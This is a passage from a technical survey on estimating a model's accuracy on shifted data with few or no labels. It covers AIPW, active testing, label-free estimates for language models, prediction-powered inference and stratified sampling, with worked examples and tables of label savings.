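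AIPW, or augmented inverse propensity weighting, was the only method that still beat random choice on average. It starts from the model's score on *n* random questions out of *N* and adds

(1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the other questions − average prediction for the sample).

The predictions come from a regression that uses earlier models' results on each question. Suppose the new model gets 70% on 50 questions, and the regression predicts 70% for those questions but 66% for the rest of a large benchmark, because the rest are harder. AIPW then lowers the estimate to about 66%. If earlier results don't help predict the new model's, the estimate stays close to the accuracy on the random sample. This protects AIPW when models change, but also limits the gain. With better models, AIPW reduced the error by 13% with 50 questions and by 2% with 200.

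In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's averages, random choice with twice as many questions beats every other method for better models but not for similar ones, although they conclude that it does so for both. For better models, random choice with 100 questions was off by 3.1 points, while AIPW with 50 was off by 4.0. For similar models, random choice with 100 questions was off by 3.3 points, while the regression with 50 was off by 2.9.

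In these experiments, the models change while the questions and correct answers stay the same. The risk is that a new model succeeds and fails on different questions from its predecessors. This failure resembles that of a label-free method whose regression line comes from the wrong kind of shift, but it is not evidence about natural shifts in data. Even with a perfect estimate of a model's MMLU score, a hospital would not know how often the model answers its own patients' questions correctly.

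*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* also reports that a fixed subset of questions generalises poorly when new models answer differently from earlier ones, and chooses a subset for each model instead. Newer methods do not need complete results from earlier models. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) uses stored answers even when the earlier models did not all answer the same questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in missing scores across 133 benchmarks and uses disagreement between predictors as a sign that a score is unreliable.

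### Active testing of language models

Active testing uses labels from the new data, so it is closer to the problem of a changed target set. A second model, called a surrogate, guides the choice of examples to label. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues found that a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times larger, even without being retrained.

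On four text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with random choice, across many settings with up to 400 labels. Because this is squared error, random choice would need about 1.5 times as many labels to match it. The researchers estimated the model's average logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rather than its accuracy, so the saving for accuracy could be different.

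The largest failure came when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the testing of a 70-billion-parameter model on film reviews. The problem disappeared when the researchers removed 136 of the 10,000 sentences, those for which the tested model had given the labelled answer a probability below about 5%. About two-thirds of them had wrong labels. Both models were confident in the same answer for these sentences, so active testing rarely picked them, and each one it did pick combined a large weight with a large loss. A user with an unlabelled target set could not remove these sentences in advance.

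The remaining third had correct labels, so ordinary confident mistakes may have contributed too. A natural shift that adds misleading cues, or a change in how people label the data, could produce many more of these mistakes. The smaller surrogate did not have this problem on the same task, perhaps because it was less sure of its answers.

On MMLU, where the surrogates were much less accurate, active testing still beat random choice in most settings but gained little or nothing in the hardest one. Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error from a single run by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs with at least 100 labels. But resampling cannot reveal a rare, heavily weighted mistake that is missing from the run's sample.

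None of these experiments involves a distribution shift, because the examples available for labelling and the test data come from random splits of the same dataset. They therefore don't show how many labels the method would save after a shift.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to models that generate free text or process images, without training a surrogate. Neyman allocation assigns labels to each group of examples in proportion to the group's size times the spread of its results. The 27/73 split in the earlier example with 1,000 images follows this rule. The method's results come close to those of an ideal version that uses the true spreads.

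### Label-free estimates for language models

Language models face natural shifts too. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds that prompts change significantly over time, between groups of users and between places. ODP-Bench compared the main label-free methods across many classifiers, but no published study appears to have done the same across many prompted language models under these shifts.

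The closest study is *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which tests nine language models on science and mathematics questions and includes ATC in the comparison. As a model writes its answer, the method records the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment. A classifier trained on a few labelled benchmarks turns this record into a probability that the answer is right, and the average probability over a new benchmark is the estimated accuracy. One training set covers both easy and hard questions by combining school arithmetic with olympiad problems. Benchmarks that differ this much in difficulty can show whether a method detects a large drop in accuracy, but they are a weaker test of whether it would detect a small drop after users change how they phrase similar questions.

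Other studies are narrower in scope. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) ranks domains by how well one model does in them. It bases the ranking on counts of predicted errors, and sometimes uses a language model to predict those errors. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) proposes a ranking for models that handle both images and text, based on the cues the models rely on.

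Calibration results offer indirect evidence, because average confidence estimates accuracy well when a model is calibrated. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts confidence without labels by checking whether a model's answers agree. When the questions changed to a different group of languages, its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so the difference would average at most 8 percentage points with this method and 14 without it. A variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the unadjusted probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

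Research on detecting individual errors also suggests that the signals weaken under shift. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a classifier reads a model's hidden layers to predict whether the model's verdict on a program is right. When the programming language changed, the chance that the classifier scored a right verdict above a wrong one fell from 76% to 67% for one model. A method based on cause and effect inside the network fell only to 73% for that model, but had no such advantage for a second model.

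Accuracy is even harder to estimate for long answers. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested a range of label-free uncertainty scores on two language models and found that all of them were close to chance at spotting errors in long answers. An estimate built on such scores could be right on average for familiar questions but would be unlikely to detect a fall in accuracy on new ones.

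## How many new labels does it take to beat a label-free estimate?

A few dozen new labels are often enough. For a model that is 80% accurate, labels for 41 randomly chosen examples match a label-free method with a mean error of 5 points, and labels for 255 match one with a mean error of 2 points. Developers can also combine the two approaches by using a small random sample to correct a label-free estimate.

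### The break-even point

A random sample's mean absolute error is about 0.8 times its standard error. Setting this equal to the label-free method's mean error *e*, written as a fraction, gives the number of labels at which the two are equally accurate:

n = (2/π) × p(1 − p)/e².

| True accuracy | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,592 | 398 | 177 | 64 | 16 |
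| 80% | 1,019 | 255 | 113 | 41 | 10 |
| 90% | 573 | 143 | 64 | 23 | 6 |
| 95% | 302 | 76 | 34 | 12 | 3 |

(The columns give the label-free method's mean error. The formula is only rough below about 20 labels.)

Label-free methods differ widely in how many labels they save. For a model with 80% accuracy, you would need about 1,600 labels to match ATC's error of 0.8 points on the natural ImageNet sets. When the target set contains new subgroups, some methods are off by 20 points, which is no better than an estimate from three labelled images.

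The table doesn't show that a labelled sample's error is more predictable than a label-free method's. The sample's standard error is at most 0.5/√n for any model accuracy and any shift, so a developer knows before labelling anything that 100 labels will give a standard error of 5 points or less. At 80% accuracy, a sample of 41 labels is off by more than 20 points only about once in 700 tries. A label-free method's mean error, however, is an average over past datasets. A method with a mean error of 5 points could have been off by 1 point on nine datasets and by 41 on the tenth, and a new shift may not resemble the first nine.

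### Correcting a label-free estimate with a few labels

In the earlier target set of 1,000 images, the model is right on 50% of the 200 uncertain images and 87.5% of the 800 confident ones, so its accuracy is 80%. If its confidence averages 60% on the first group and 95% on the second, the overall average is 88%, which is 8 points too high as an estimate of accuracy.

A developer labels 100 random images. By chance, the sample contains 26 images of the kind the model is less confident about, instead of the expected 20, and the model is right on 78 of the 100. Its average confidence on the sample is 85.9%, so it was overconfident by 7.9 points. Subtracting that from the average confidence on the whole target set gives 88 − 7.9 = 80.1%, which is closer to the truth than either the average confidence (88%) or the sample accuracy (78%).

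In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this correction into a general method with confidence intervals. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". It uses a control variate, a second quantity whose known average helps reduce the noise in an estimate. Here the control variate is confidence, whose average over the target set is known without labels.

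Let cᵢ be 1 if the model is right on image *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and let gᵢ be a label-free prediction of cᵢ, such as the model's confidence. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = (average c in the sample) + λ × (average g in the target set − average g in the sample).

With λ = 0 this is the plain random-sample estimate, and with λ = 1 it is the correction in the example. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, because a random sample has the same average g as the target set in expectation, so the bracket averages zero. This holds even if g is inaccurate or uncalibrated. For example, adding 0.1 to every gᵢ would leave the estimate unchanged.

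If the target set is much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(c) − 2λ Cov(c, g) + λ² Var(g)) / n.

The variance is lowest at λ = Cov(c, g)/Var(g), where it equals (1 − r²) × Var(c)/n. Here *r* is the correlation between c and g across the target images. Each label is then worth 1/(1 − r²) labels in a plain random sample, so 100 labels are worth 110 at a correlation of 0.3, 133 at 0.5, and 196 at 0.7.

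In the example, r is 0.375 and the best λ is 1.07. The standard error falls from 4.0 to 3.7 points, so the 100 labels give the precision of 116 labels used alone. If a shift made confidence unrelated to correctness, the best λ would be zero, and the standard error would be 4.0 points, the same as for the plain sample. Keeping λ at 1 would raise it to 4.2 points. If the model instead became more confident on its mistakes than on its correct answers, by the same margin as before, keeping λ at 1 would raise it to 4.7. The estimate would still be right on average in both cases.

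The developer has to estimate the best λ from the same few labels, which adds variance. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for Gaussian data, the benefit outweighs this added variance only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. The possible loss is small, since useless predictions raise the variance by only about 5% with 20 labels and 1% with 100. Reusing the labels also introduces a slight bias and tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other avoids the bias, but raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 100.

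Label-free methods that score each image separately, such as ATC and Aries, can also supply the predictions. The nuclear norm can't, because it produces a single number for the whole target set.

The labelled images must be a random sample of the target set, so old source labels can't replace them. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested a non-random sample, choosing labelled ImageNet photographs that tended to resemble one class. The 90% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy 50% of the time with 50 labels and only 16% of the time with 500, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value. Reweighting the labelled images to match the target set restored coverage to between 91% and 94%, but this method assumes covariate shift.

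### Sorting the images by confidence first

Stratified sampling prevents the lopsided sample in the example from arising at all. The developer sorts the target set by confidence, divides it into groups, and labels a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 20 labels from the less confident images and 80 from the rest, the share of correct predictions is itself the estimate, with no weights or fitted λ. Its variance is

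(1/n) Σ W_h p_h(1 − p_h),

where W_h is the share of the target set in group *h* and p_h is the model's accuracy there. This is lower than a plain random sample's variance by Σ W_h (p_h − p)²/n, so the gain depends only on how much accuracy differs between the groups. In the example, the standard error is the 3.7 points already given for the 20/80 split, the same as for the corrected estimate with the best λ.

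Bad calibration alone therefore doesn't reduce the gain from stratifying. If a shift makes the model 10 points too confident on every image, the groups stay the same and so does the gain. The gain shrinks when a shift makes accuracy more even across the groups. If accuracy on the confident images falls from 87.5% to 70%, 100 stratified labels estimate overall accuracy as precisely as 103 random ones, down from 116. If accuracy is the same in every group, stratifying gives no gain.

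This protection applies only when the labels are allocated in proportion to group size. Other splits can do worse than random sampling, as happened earlier when 80 of the 100 labels went to the uncertain images. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured this on 19 question-answering systems, where human annotators judged whether the cited evidence supported each answer. When labels were allocated by an automatic scorer's predicted uncertainty, the effect on squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the top-scoring group's share fell from 25 labels to 5 because the scorer was almost certain that the answers in it were supported, when only 77% of them were.

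Once the groups are fine enough, correcting the estimate as well adds little. Liu and colleagues found that with ten groups, the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Using too many groups can increase the error when labels are scarce. On one of their datasets, dividing 100 labels among 40 groups left 30 groups with two labels each, and using 20 groups gave a smaller error.

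### Measured savings

The most useful results for natural shifts come from Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*. They estimated the accuracy of a CLIP model that had no training on the specific tasks, using ten groups based either on its own confidence or on predictions from a larger CLIP model. The table gives the number of labels needed to match 100 random ones, calculated from their squared errors:

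| Target set | Own confidence, proportional | Larger model, proportional | Own confidence, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73 | 51 | 92 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 74 | 54 | 97 |
| ObjectNet | 72 | 45 | 106 |
| ImageNet-R | 61 | 30 | 58 |
| ImageNet-A | 95 | 59 | 138 |
| PCam (tissue patches) | 99 | 98 | 105 |

Proportional sampling saved about a quarter of the labels on both ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, and the saving roughly doubled with the larger model. On ImageNet-A, the model's own confidence was nearly useless. The unequal allocation did worse than random sampling on three of the six sets. The paper's headline claim is a roughly tenfold saving on CIFAR-10, but its detailed results show at most a fivefold saving, which required a proxy calibrated with labels from half of the dataset.

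CLIP has no ImageNet source data in the usual sense, so these results don't show what happens when a model's data change. To test that, Fogliato and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and RxRx1, and compared results on familiar and unfamiliar domains. Stratified sampling tended to save fewer labels on the unfamiliar domains. On iWildCam's new camera locations, the unequal allocation was usually worse than the proportional one and often worse than random sampling.

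Most of the other measured label savings come from data without a shift. Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of five networks on ImageNet's ordinary validation images. Correcting the networks' confidence made each label worth about 1.5 randomly chosen labels, or 1.29 in a test with 10,000 labels. The method also ranked the five networks more accurately.

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated scientific quantities instead of model accuracy, but the calculation is the same for an average. They counted how many labels it took to establish a finding, such as that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms:

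| Question | Shift | Random sample | With predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral galaxies | None | 449 | 189 |
| Deforestation in the Amazon | None | 35 | 21 |
| Gene expression | None | 900 | 764 |
| Income and age | Covariate shift, created by resampling | 282 | 177 |

In the income example, the researchers over-sampled women among the unlabelled people, so they knew the weights needed to correct for it. They also tested one natural shift, between plankton images from 2013 and 2014, where the method assumed that only the proportion of plankton had changed. Its interval contained the true count, but the test used no labels from 2014, so it doesn't show how many new labels the method would save.

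*Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends these corrections to true and false positive rates and to AUC, with versions for covariate shift. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines them with active testing, using the predictions both to choose which images to label and to reduce the variance of the weighted estimate.

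### When a small sample isn't enough

Random sampling takes many labels when a class is rare. If ocelots appear in 1% of photographs, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, and finding 100 ocelots this way would take about 10,000 labels. Labelling only the photographs that the model classifies as ocelots takes few labels and is enough to estimate precision, but it can't show how many ocelots the model misses.

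**Expert labels.** Angelopoulos and colleagues' deforestation labels came largely from field visits, so needing 21 labels instead of 35 matters. Using less careful annotators to save money biases the accuracy estimate, and a larger sample doesn't reduce that bias. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a model that is 80% accurate loses 4 points of measured accuracy on images it classified correctly and gains back little on the others.

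When data keep changing, a labeled sample measures accuracy only at the time it was drawn. Suppose a developer labels 100 images a month and accuracy is about 80%. The difference between two months' estimates has a standard error of 5.7 points, so a five-point fall would be hard to distinguish from chance. With about 500 labels a month, such a fall would be twice the standard error. Adding earlier months' labels reduces the noise but assumes that accuracy hasn't changed. Updating a label-free estimate takes almost no work, so a sudden drop in it can be a reason to buy new labels early.

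**Nearly equal models.** A developer would need about 12,800 labels for each model to make a one-point difference in accuracy twice its standard error, if the two models were tested on separate samples. Testing both on the same images reduces this to about 4,000 labels if exactly one model is right on 10% of images. The developer can also skip every image on which the models predict the same class, since they are then both right or both wrong. If their predictions differ on 15% of images, labeling about 600 of those images gives the same precision.

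Those 600 labels would show only the difference in accuracy between the two models, not how accurate either one is. Methods that improve individual accuracy estimates may not help with the comparison. Liu and colleagues found that a method could estimate each system's accuracy with less error yet be worse at choosing the best system.
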